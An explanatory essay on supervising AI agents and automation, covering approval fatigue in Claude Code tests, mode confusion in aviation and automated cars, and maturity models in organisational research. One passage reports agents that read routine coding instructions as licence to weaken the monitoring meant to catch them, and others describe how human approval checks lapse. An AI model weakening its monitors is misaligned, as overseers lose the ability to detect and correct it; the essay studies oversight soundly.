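Approval fatigue can make human supervision of AI agents fail even when nothing has broken down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid professional testers in a practice environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The second model in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

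Planted commands test attention better than approval rates do. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but if 98% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 98%. The 13.6% figure still warrants caution, because Anthropic was making the case for a new default and the testers had less to lose than they would in their own projects. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been clicking quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the decline.

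If the refund shop's clerks caught 13.6% of the agent's mistakes instead of 80%, the refund amount above which review saves money would rise from $62.50 to about $370. At 5%, it would be $1,000. If reviewing refunds is like reviewing commands, a clerk who approves 50 refunds a day could be near the lower rate by closing time. The shop would do better to measure its own clerks' catch rate at several times of day than to infer it from the agent's level.

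Anthropic compared people with an automated check, so its test can't show how well people would do under looser human supervision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer to showing this, with a randomised experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which overreached. Participants in one group acted as humans in the loop, ruling on the agent's requests as they came up. Another group first set four rules, so that only some actions led to a request.

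In the initial sample of 94 people, the group with rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach. That group had only 16 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is about 10 to 40 points). The result still weakens the case for replacing case-by-case judgement with permissions set in advance, because a rule can allow cases that its author didn't think of. For example, if the shop lets the agent refund delivery fees of any amount, the agent can refund a $400 fee without asking anyone.

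The people in the human-in-the-loop group refused about 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The tasks differed in many ways, but the frequency of bad requests is a likely reason for the gap. Someone who sees seven bad requests in 18 has more cause to stay alert than someone who sees one after dozens of harmless commands. A refund agent with a 2% error rate is much closer to the second case. Having a person approve every action may therefore work best while an agent is unreliable and less well as it improves.

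*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes oversight of individual actions as "already showing strain". Reviewing larger pieces of work may hold people's attention better. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that users treat the two kinds of approval differently, but it doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes in plans, because plans may need changes more often.

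Watching an agent closely has its own drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on web pages designed to manipulate their users. Supervision helped mainly because people often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They avoided some tricks without recognising them. But supervising also narrowed their attention, increased their mental load and made them feel less in control. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions as the screen changed.

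### What changes as people use agents more

If autonomy were a single quantity, different measures of it should rise and fall together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives several measures of how people work with its agents. A "turn" runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | What Anthropic compared | Change | Human involvement |
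|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | Users with under 50 sessions and with 750 | About 20% to over 40% | Less |
| Turns the user interrupts | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users | 5% to about 9% | More |
| Length of the longest 0.1% of turns | October 2025 and January 2026 | Under 25 minutes to over 45 | Less |
| Length of a typical turn | The same few months | Stayed around 45 seconds | No clear change |
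| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff | August and December 2025 | 5.4 to 3.3 | Less |
| Agents' actions with some human involvement | Very simple and highly complex tasks | 87% to 67% | Less |

Experienced users give fewer approvals and interrupt more often, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from checking each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but only 32% of interruptions supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happen because the user already has enough help. The figures also don't include how many mistakes users missed, so they can't show whether monitoring works as well as checking each step.

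These are observations of people who chose how to work, not an experiment. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users finding a setting they would have preferred from the start.

Claude Code's longest turns lengthened steadily, without jumps when new models came out. This suggests that autonomy in practice depends on users' trust and the size of the jobs they delegate, as well as on the model's capability. The trend reversed slightly after mid-January, as the number of users doubled by mid-February. Judged by its longest turns, Claude Code became much more autonomous over the autumn, but the typical turn hardly changed.

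The agent also affects how much people are involved. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it asks more often than users interrupt it. So an agent can have broad permission to act and still consult its user often. About a third of Claude Code's stops offer the user a choice between approaches and 11% ask for approval before an action, so counting approvals would miss most of these exchanges.

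The same person can supervise an agent more or less closely even when its settings stay the same. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched agents depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several didn't always read the reasoning an agent displayed, because it took too much time or attention. One said that following it too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

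"More autonomous" can therefore describe several changes, including fewer approvals, longer unattended work and fewer corrections, and these don't always occur together. Suppose the refund shop stops requiring approval below $50, and its clerks start checking the payment log and cancelling twice as many refunds during the one-day hold. The AI would move up a level in a scheme based on approvals, although the clerks might spend as much time supervising it as before.

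## What goes wrong when systems change mode

A clerk who supervises a refund agent has to know which mode it is in. Suppose the shop starts requiring approval for $50 refunds again on Monday, and a clerk who was off that day assumes the agent still pays them without approval. The requests sit in the queue while customers wait. The opposite mistake costs the shop money, because a clerk who thinks a colleague is approving large refunds, when the agent is actually paying them on its own, has no reason to check the payment log.

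Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about which mode a system is in or what that mode does. It is the main safety objection to operating modes, because each added mode is another that people can misidentify or misunderstand.

### Counting the changes

A system with n modes can have up to n(n − 1) different mode changes, because it may be able to switch from each mode to any of the n − 1 others. The shop's three modes allow 6 changes, five modes allow 20, and Claude Code's six permission modes allow 30. A person can miss any of these changes, or notice it and misunderstand the new mode.

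Designers can rule out some mode changes. The shop could require an account under suspicion to spend a month with a clerk approving each refund before it returns to unattended refunds. Separate settings quickly increase the number of possible changes, though. Codex has three choices for what the agent can reach and three for when it asks for approval, which makes nine combinations and 72 possible changes between them. Two settings are still easier to learn than nine unrelated modes, as long as each works the same way regardless of the other.

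The trigger for a mode change matters as much as the number of modes. When the size of a refund selects the mode, the clerk hardly needs to track anything, because only requests that need approval arrive in the queue. Mode confusion is mostly a risk when the shop changes the rules for every refund, for example because fraud rises in December. The clerk then can't tell from an individual request that the rules have changed.

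*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to three causes: people misidentify the current mode, they don't understand what it does, or they can't predict what comes next. Labeling the mode clearly helps with the first but much less with the other two.

### Pilots and cockpit automation

Much of the early evidence comes from airliners. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a programmed route for most of a flight. The system offers at least five ways to change altitude and also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude.

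Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high. The incidents the pilots described are more informative. In 28 reports, the system had changed mode without a command. Typically, a pilot had chosen a rate of climb or descent, the airspeed left its target range, and the system abandoned the chosen rate to correct the speed.

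After also watching ten crews in training, Sarter and Woods put 20 pilots through a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown such cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Most of them handled routine tasks well. The questions about less common situations went worse:

| What the pilot had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 of 20 included the step of disconnecting the automatic throttle |
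| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 of 20 named both |
| Say at what altitude the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew |
| Explain how to leave the automatic approach mode once it has locked on | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

Disconnecting the throttle matters because, below 64 knots, the automation pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back. The answers show what the pilots knew, which may differ from what they would have done. Two pilots suggested holding the levers back by hand, which might have worked.

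Later in the flight, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and the guidance symbols vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Many systems signal a problem by no longer showing something, which seems to be a poor way to get attention.

Some pilots also entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would act on it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But on most tasks the two groups differed little, so a thousand hours of ordinary flying had left many gaps in the experienced pilots' knowledge. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Rare situations give people few chances to discover such gaps.

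The same experiment gives some support to modes. When pilots had to join a course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced ones used a simple control panel that let them keep looking up, while five of the six trainees programmed the computer. For an unexpected descent from 29,000 feet, which allowed more time, most of the experienced pilots programmed the computer. The experienced pilots matched the mode to the situation, as defenders of modes hope. They also explained that switching out of the programmed mode and back would have made it harder to keep track of the active settings.

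Sarter and Woods had no comparison group flying with fewer modes, so they couldn't measure how many errors the extra modes caused. They also chose situations that were likely to expose problems. The results show that trained professionals can misunderstand modes they use every week, but not how often this endangers a flight.

### Air Inter Flight 148

Flight 148 left Lyon for Strasbourg on the evening of 20 January 1992 with 96 people on board an Airbus A320. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes a misunderstanding that began before the descent. The pilots planned to follow a radio beam towards one end of the runway and then circle to land from the other. The controller expected them to approach directly from the other end, but the aircraft's height and speed by then ruled that out. When he told them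 their plan would mean a delay, they chose to fly the complete procedure for approaching from the other end, and he offered to steer them by radar to shorten it.

While the controller guided them, the pilots relaxed and paid less attention to their own position. The guidance put them left of the approach path, and they suddenly had to correct their course, prepare the flaps and landing gear, and start descending at about the same time.

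The captain had noted that the approach called for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320, pilots set the descent with one knob and read the value in one window. The number is an angle in one mode and a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute in the other. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The name of the active mode appeared near the number.

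The aircraft began its descent at the right place, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon, but descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. The autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode, and its setting had not changed since the last turn. The Commission of Investigation considered it "quite probable" that the captain forgot to switch to angle mode, didn't switch properly, or entered the wrong value, but it could not establish which. It considered a fault in the control unit very improbable but did not rule it out.

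The aircraft began its descent at 5,000 feet, about 2,400 feet above the part of the mountain it hit. Descending that far at 800 feet per minute would have taken three minutes, and the aircraft would have passed over the mountain well before then. At 3,300 feet per minute it took about 43 seconds. According to the FAA, the captain remarked on the need to watch the descent about 30 seconds after it began. About 15 seconds later the aircraft hit the mountain at 2,620 feet. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* puts the normal height at that point at about 4,300 feet. Eighty-seven people died and nine survived.

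If the captain did forget the switch, the automation stayed in a mode that he believed he had left. The arrows in the diagram therefore don't cover every mistake, because people can also believe that the mode has changed when it hasn't.

A mode error probably began the accident, but it became fatal only because of poor supervision and a missing safeguard. The instruments showed an excessive vertical speed, a nose-down attitude and a rising airspeed, and neither pilot reacted in time. They spoke little, skipped required checks and concentrated on their horizontal position. The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320, and the co-pilot had 61. They were flying through cloud in the dark, and the aircraft had no system to warn them of approaching ground.

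### Handing a car back to its driver

The pilots of Flight 148 had less than a minute to notice their mistake. A driver who is reading when an automated car needs help may have only a few seconds. UN Regulation No. 157 sets out how this handover should work in cars that keep their lane on a motorway while the driver does something else:

1. The car detects that it will soon leave the conditions it can handle, or that something unexpected has happened, and demands that the driver take over.
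2. It keeps driving while it waits, and within four seconds it makes the alert more insistent.
3. The driver looks up, works out what is going on and takes the wheel, which switches the system off.
4. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first alert. It slows down in its lane until it stops, braking at no more than about 4 m/s².

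If the car knows about the problem in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it has to alert the driver early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver doesn't take over. The distance needed rises steeply with speed. The regulation first allowed these systems up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in the ten-second wait | 167 m | 361 m |
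| Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total | about 200 m | about 525 m |

The ten seconds allowed under the UN rule is enough for most drivers but not all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and almost 26 seconds. The average was about three seconds in the earlier experiments the paper reviewed, many of which were more urgent. Under the UN rule, the car could have stopped before the slowest driver took over.

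Takeover times measure when a driver takes control, not when they understand the traffic. Someone can grab the wheel within three seconds and still not know a motorcycle is beside the car, so a short takeover time is weak evidence of a safe handover.

The minimum-risk manoeuvre also shows why a level number doesn't identify a mode. Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues point out in *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) that the car is still highly automated during this manoeuvre. The level hasn't changed, but a passenger should now expect the car to stop on the motorway.

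### Unclear authority in AI agents

A refund or coding agent can usually stop and wait for a person, so the handover is less hurried. The harder problem is that the user and the agent may be working from different assumptions about what the agent is allowed to do.

Users can lose track of the mode when defaults change. Most interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode instead of Manual, so a user who relies on habit may wait for permission requests that never come. People also set limits in conversation. An instruction such as "Don't refund anyone until I'm back" works like a mode, but no status line shows it, and the agent may lose track of it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained them to do better.

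An agent can also read too much into an instruction it does remember. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. A better mode display wouldn't prevent this, because the display can be correct while the agent and the user disagree about what the mode permits.

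Delegation makes it harder still to know which permissions apply. Suppose the refund agent passes 20 disputes to helper agents at 9:00, and at 9:05 a clerk switches the refund agent to drafting only. The clerk's screen would show "drafting only" whether or not the helpers had stopped issuing refunds. They will stop if they check the refund agent's current permissions before each payment, but will continue if they copied its permissions when they started.

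### Remedies and their evidence

Koopman's rule that exactly one mode applies at a time settles who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that everyone involved knows who that is. Flight 148 was probably in one clear vertical mode throughout its descent, yet its crew seem not to have known which.

Sarter and Woods suggest having fewer and simpler modes, though they expect customers with different needs to push designers the other way. Flemisch and colleagues likewise warn against offering every technically possible level of automation. This advice is plausible because pilots in the simulator already stuck to a few familiar methods. But neither team tested whether removing modes reduces errors, and removing a useful one has drawbacks. If the shop dropped its large-refund mode, it would have to review the small refunds too or let the large ones through without review.

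The A320 already displayed its active mode, which is the most obvious remedy for mode confusion. *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, a chapter of the accident report, criticizes modern cockpits for indicating modes in small letters and digits that pilots have to look at directly and decode. It called for an unambiguous number in the window and for the target value on the main flight display. The window now shows "-3300" instead of "-33". This is a better fix than a larger label because a pilot who expects "-3.3" can see that something is wrong without thinking about modes. The change probably reduces errors, but the investigators published no count of errors before and after it.

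The shop could easily make the same mistake. If a box labelled "limit" means dollars per refund in one mode and refunds per day in another, "50" is a sensible entry in both. Writing "$50 per refund" or "50 refunds per day" removes the ambiguity.

Confirming every change is more burdensome. Sarter and Woods discuss requiring every member of a team, human and machine, to agree to any input before it takes effect. They doubt that this makes sense, since automation is supposed to reduce people's work. Frequent confirmations could also become a formality, as they did for the testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code.

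A shop can halve the number of mode changes that need confirmation by asking only when a change gives the agent more freedom. With five nested settings, 10 of the 20 possible changes add permissions and 10 remove them. The software can remove permissions automatically, because an unpaid refund can wait for a clerk. A car can't use the same rule, because taking control away from the automation is dangerous when the driver is asleep. The car needs a response from the driver before it hands over control.

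The best-supported remedy is a safeguard that works in every mode. A ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground, regardless of which mode or mistake caused the danger. The FAA reports that in the five years before 1975, the United States averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which crews flew into the ground while in control of the aircraft. Airlines installed the warning system between 1974 and 1976. From 1975 to 1989, no year had more than two such accidents, and ten of the years had none. Air traffic procedures also changed, so the warning system may not account for all of this large drop.

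Air Inter had tried the system in 1976 and 1977 and rejected it because it gave too many alarms on normal flights. The Commission thought that fixing this would probably have required the airline to change how it flew its approaches, which were unusually fast. People are likely to switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting ordinary work, so its limits have to fit that work.

For the refund agent, the equivalent is a cap in the payment system that the agent cannot change. If the shop limits total refunds to $5,000 a day, a clerk who selects the wrong mode can lose at most $5,000 before the next morning. The cap works even if nobody knows which mode the agent is in. OpenAI describes a separate monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. That could catch more than a cap, provided the agent can't edit the monitor.

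### Whether ladders escape the problem

A ladder can reduce mode confusion if a system stays on one level for months. A shop that moves its agent up a level once a year has one change to announce and can train every clerk beforehand. This is an advantage over changing the rules whenever fraud rises.

The advantage shrinks once the ladder has a demotion rule. An agent that drops from level 3 to level 1 when monitoring detects an anomaly has changed mode, probably while the clerks are busy. They have to notice the drop, know that they must now approve each action, and know what will end the demotion.

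A system at a higher level may also offer more modes and therefore more transitions between them, as Flemisch and colleagues point out. One car may contain features at several driving levels, and the driver has to know which one is active. If a car's most automated feature is at level k and every lower level remains available, the car has k + 1 modes and up to k(k + 1) transitions between them. That is up to 6 transitions for a Level 2 car, 12 for Level 3 and 20 for Level 4.

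People's roles can become simpler again at the top of the ladder. Passengers in a driverless taxi with no steering wheel never have to take over, so they can't misjudge whose turn it is to drive. The company's remote staff may still face that problem, but the company can train them and give them one job. The problem is harder to avoid in a privately owned car that drives itself only on the motorway, because its owner has to change roles on almost every trip.

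## What organisational research says about stages and delegation

A private car may change its owner's role several times in one trip, but a company usually changes more slowly. Maturity models for AI agents assume that organisations advance through a fixed sequence of stages. Researchers have tested theories of this kind, called stage models, for other kinds of computing since the 1970s. They have also studied how organisations delegate decisions to people, which is the closest precedent for delegating them to AI.

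### Nolan's stages of computing

The best-known stage model of computing began with three companies. As King and Kraemer (1984), in *Evolution and organizational information systems*, recount, Richard Nolan plotted their computing budgets in 1973 and saw an S-shaped curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then slow growth again. He used the turning points to divide the curve into four stages:

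1. **Initiation:** the company introduces computers for basic needs and plans very little.
2. **Contagion:** users want more, and costs rise quickly.
3. **Control:** managers react by centralising computing, setting standards and charging departments for what they use, often too strictly.
4. **Integration:** managers refine the controls so that people can use computers well without runaway costs, and growth slows.

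Nolan first presented the stages as a hypothesis. By 1979 he was calling them an "empirically supported theory", although the slowdown he had predicted hadn't happened. He attributed the continued growth to new technology and what companies had learned about using it, and he added two more stages, data administration and maturity. He now predicted that costs would level off at the end of stage 6. King and Kraemer object that he rewrote the premises to fit the result. Proponents of AI ladders could do the same, because they can always cite a new generation of models to justify another level.

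The plateau of an S-curve is also hard to foresee. In the standard version, a budget B with a ceiling K grows at a rate of r(1 − B/K). If r is 40% a year, a budget at 10% of its ceiling grows at 36% a year. If the ceiling is really ten times higher, the same budget is at only 1% of it and grows at 39.6%. A change in hardware prices could easily hide the difference, so a company can't tell from its spending during a boom how close it is to the ceiling. A company that judges its AI maturity by its growing use of agents has the same problem.

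Independent tests mostly did not support Nolan's stages. According to King and Kraemer, a study of 273 organisations failed to confirm that mature computing departments manage their data more formally. In King and Kraemer's own data from 56 cities in ten countries, the cities with the most "mature" computing policies also had the most problems with computing. The problems may have led to the policies, since a city in trouble has more reason to adopt strict controls. *A Critique of the Stage Hypothesis* (Benbasat and colleagues, 1984) reviewed seven studies and concluded that they cast "considerable doubt" on the stages as an explanation.

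Nolan's stage model also had some support. *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems* (Mahmood and Becker, 1985) found that users' satisfaction was related to Nolan's measures of maturity, though each measure alone predicted it only weakly. This suggests that the measures capture something useful, but not that companies go through the stages in order.

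King and Kraemer distinguish theories that describe a direction of change from theories that describe a mechanism. Nolan's stages mostly describe a direction, with maturity at the end. A mechanism might be that a company keeps a policy while it works well enough and replaces it when conditions change. Change of this kind has no fixed end point, so a company can swing back and forth, for example between centralising and decentralising. The refund shop that brings back approvals every December fits this mechanism better than it fits a theory of progress towards maturity.

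Managers kept using Nolan's model anyway. One suggested reason, which Watkins reports in *Analysing Stages of IT Development*, is that no other model explicitly described how computing departments develop over time.

### The Capability Maturity Model

The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) has better evidence. It rates how a company develops software. At level 1, developers work ad hoc. At level 2, they use the same processes consistently, but with few written standards and little training. Level 3 adds defined standards and compulsory training, level 4 adds measurement, and level 5 adds continuous improvement. To reach a level, a company has to follow most of the practices assigned to that level.

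*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 software products from one large IT company. Products developed at higher levels of process maturity had better quality. The more disciplined processes took extra work, but they saved more work than they added because there were fewer defects to fix. On balance, the company developed software faster and with less effort.

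A later study followed one company for 20 years as it rose from level 1 to level 5 while building a single inventory system. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, analysed 7,545 defects and estimated what share of them were severe, meaning that the software crashed or failed at something important. For defects found during development, the share depended on the kind of project:

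| Kind of project | Severe defects at level 1 | Severe defects at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Complex | 66% | 45% |
| Clearly specified | 64% | 47% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% |

Small or vaguely specified projects also showed little difference during development. Moving up the maturity levels therefore seems to help most with large, complex work that has a clear goal. A shop that refunds delivery fees might gain very little from it.

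These percentages are shares of the defects that people found, which makes them harder to interpret. The severe share could fall from 69% to 44% without the team preventing a single severe defect, if it found 56 more minor ones for every 100 defects it used to find. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because earlier research had found fewer defects overall at higher levels. The company could also have improved in other ways over the 20 years. Team experience and staff turnover made no significant difference, and the company's level didn't simply rise over time, since it dropped from level 3 to level 2 in year 13. But that drop was brief and happened only once, so it helps little in separating the effect of the level from the effects of other changes.

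Agrawal and Chari studied 37 level 5 projects in four organisations. Most of the factors that earlier research had linked to effort, quality and development time mattered less in these projects. But the study included no projects at lower levels, so it couldn't directly measure the effect of level 5.

A ladder can also look better than it is because companies that gain nothing from it tend to stop climbing. Suppose 100 companies start, 40 of them become 20% more productive, and 60 gain nothing. The average gain is 8%. If 45 of those 60 give up, 55 companies remain, and their average gain is 14.5%. A survey of companies at the higher levels would therefore give an estimate nearly double the true benefit. Following one company for 20 years avoids comparing different companies, but a company that stayed with the programme that long may be one of the 40 that gained.

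None of this shows that the levels have to come in the prescribed order. Assessors place a company at level 3 only if it also has the level 2 practices, so the rating rule guarantees the sequence. The CMM's successor, the CMMI, offered an alternative in which a company rated each area of its work separately and chose which to improve first. Microsoft's model for AI agents is closer to this version, since Microsoft advises against a single overall score.

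A rating can also become a goal in itself. Krishnan, Mukhopadhyay and Zubrow (2000) note in *Software Process Models and Project Performance* that the US Defense Department used the CMM to assess contractors. A contractor that needs level 3 to win work has a reason to satisfy the assessors whether or not its software improves. Insurers and boards could create the same incentive if they start asking for a minimum level of AI maturity.

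### Measuring capabilities instead of maturity

Forsgren, Humble and Kim reject maturity models for software delivery in *Accelerate* (2018). In a passage that TechTarget reprinted, they object that these models treat maturity as an end point, prescribe the same path for every team, reward companies for installing tools instead of getting results, and keep their levels fixed while technology changes. Forsgren told TechBeacon that reaching the end point can do harm, because leaders may withdraw money, time and attention once they think the work is complete.

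Their alternative is a list of 24 capabilities in no particular order, such as automated testing, monitoring and working in small batches. A team measures how quickly its changes reach users and how often they fail, then works on whichever capability is holding it back. The refund shop would track its losses and customers' waiting times, and might find that a better reversal tool would help more than giving the agent more autonomy.

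*Accelerate* draws on over 23,000 survey responses from more than 2,000 organisations. The best teams could get a finished change to users in about an hour, while others took months, and the fast teams' changes also failed less often. The software developer Martin Fowler recommends the book in his foreword but cautions that surveys record people's perceptions, and he wants other research teams to confirm the results with other methods. The surveys didn't compare companies that followed a maturity ladder with companies that didn't, so they are better evidence for the capabilities the book recommends than for its argument against climbing levels in order.

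The same research grew into DORA, a programme at Google Cloud. For years DORA sorted teams into elite, high, medium and low performers, much like a ladder. According to DX's *What the 2025 DORA Report means for your AI strategy* (2025), it dropped those groups in 2025 and now describes seven team profiles, including one for teams stuck with old systems.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on nearly 5,000 survey responses, and 90% of the respondents used AI at work. People who relied on AI more reported faster software delivery, but also more failed changes and more unplanned fixes. DORA describes AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. It tested 15 capabilities that might affect how much AI helps, and seven of them did:

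| Capability | Where AI helped more | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clear policy on AI | Individual effectiveness, organisational performance, less friction at work | None reported |
| Good internal data | Organisational performance | None reported |
| AI access to internal data | Individual effectiveness, code quality | None reported |
| Frequent saves and easy reversal of changes | Individual effectiveness, team performance | None reported |
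| Small batches of work | Product performance, less friction | Smaller gain in individual effectiveness |
| Focus on users | Team performance | AI hurt team performance where this was missing |
| Good shared internal tools | Organisational performance | More friction |

The table supports one part of the case for ladders, because it suggests that AI helps a company more once it has certain foundations in place. But DORA found no order among the seven foundations, and each helps with different things. A company that wants better code might start with data access, while one whose teams are struggling might start with its focus on users.

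DORA cautions that it compared people with more and less AI use and can't be sure what caused the differences. The 15 capabilities and ten outcomes also made up to 150 combinations, some of which could stand out by chance. The survey also provides little evidence about autonomy, because it measured how much people relied on AI, trusted it and turned to it by default. In the summer of 2025, 61% of respondents had never used an agent that works in the background. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026 AI was writing more than half of the code that developers merged, and that the gains were still uneven. CircleCI (2026) reports that the teams falling behind put AI-generated code through checks they had built for human speed. That is consistent with DORA's view of AI as an amplifier, but CircleCI sells testing software and has a commercial interest in this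 explanation.

### Fitting the structure to the work

Contingency theory is the main alternative to stage models in organisational research. According to this theory, the best structure for a company depends on conditions such as its technology and how quickly its market changes.

Joan Woodward's *Industrial Organization* (1965) compared about 100 manufacturers in south Essex. A first-line supervisor typically had about 23 workers in firms that made items singly or in small batches, about 48 in mass production, and about 15 in continuous processes such as oil refining. The successful firms in each group tended to be close to that group's typical structure. The number of workers per supervisor rose and then fell as technology advanced from the first group to the last, so a firm couldn't have found the right number by always increasing it or always reducing it.

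In *Organization and Environment* (1967), Lawrence and Lorsch found that the right structure also varied within a company. They studied ten firms in the plastics, food and container industries. In plastics, research departments faced open-ended problems, while factories needed predictable routines. The most successful firms let these departments work in very different ways and worked hard to coordinate them. Setting a single AI autonomy level for a whole company would remove that kind of difference.

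Later tests were less encouraging. Pennings (1975) examined 40 branch offices of an American brokerage firm and found that an office's performance had little to do with how well its structure fitted its environment. The theory can also become circular if researchers decide that a structure "fits" because the firm succeeded. The refund shop can avoid this by writing down in advance which conditions call for which mode and then checking whether losses fall.

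### Formal and real authority

A person with the right to make a decision may not control it in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A manager who knows nothing about a proposal will often approve what a better-informed subordinate recommends, which gives the subordinate real authority even though the manager keeps formal authority.

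In the refund shop, a clerk has formal authority over every refund that needs approval. A simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's model shows how much real authority the clerk keeps. Suppose the agent always proposes something, and its proposal is right with probability α. The clerk investigates a share E of the cases and always gets those right. If a right decision is worth B, the expected value per case is:

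EB + (1 − E)αB − (cost of investigating)

Investigating one more case gains (1 − α)B on average, because investigation only helps when the agent is wrong. If the total cost is BE²/2, a clerk with no proposals to rely on would investigate everything. With the agent's proposals, the net value is highest when E = 1 − α.

The clerk should investigate 20% of cases if the agent is right 80% of the time, but only 2% if it is right 98% of the time. In the second case, the clerk still approves every refund, but the agent effectively decides 98% of them, and the clerk catches only 2% of its mistakes. The cost formula is invented, but a better agent gets less checking under any formula where each extra check costs more than the last.

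Approval fatigue may therefore be partly a sensible response to a good agent. Making each investigation take less effort gives people more incentive to investigate, but telling them to pay more attention doesn't.

Aghion and Tirole's argument for delegating is harder to apply to AI. In their model, subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they expect to have the final say, and close supervision discourages them because a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule them. A refund agent's effort depends on its training, instructions and computing budget, and there is no obvious reason for it to investigate less because a clerk often overrules it. The shop can therefore check the agent much more closely than it would check an employee, without discouraging it.

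The clerks are still employees, though. If the shop lets the agent overrule them, they may stop looking into cases at all, and the shop could lose the people it relies on as a fallback.

### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

Some organisations move authority around many times a day. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, describe high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Their examples include US Navy aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system. They found that the same people switched between three ways of working:

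| Situation | Who has authority | How people coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Senior ranks | Orders and standard procedures |
| High tempo | Those with the most relevant skill, whatever their rank | Constant communication and adjustment |
| Emergency | People assigned in advance | Rehearsed plans for that emergency |

When an aircraft carrier is launching and landing planes, senior officers may defer to lower-ranking specialists who know the job better. When air traffic gets heavy, other controllers gather around the busiest one to help watch for trouble, and supervisors assist instead of giving orders. Once things calm down, the normal hierarchy returns, and the crew would not consider this a step down in maturity.

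In both the refund shop and the carrier, authority goes to whoever understands the current situation best, even though the shop tightens control when fraud rises and the carrier loosens its hierarchy under pressure. In the shop, that person may be the agent for ordinary delivery fees, but is more likely to be an experienced clerk during a wave of fraud that the agent has never seen before.

Carriers can switch like this because their crews train together constantly. They also separate the right to act from the right to stop. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck can suspend flight operations. A shop could easily copy this by letting any clerk pause the agent, even those who aren't allowed to change its refund limit.

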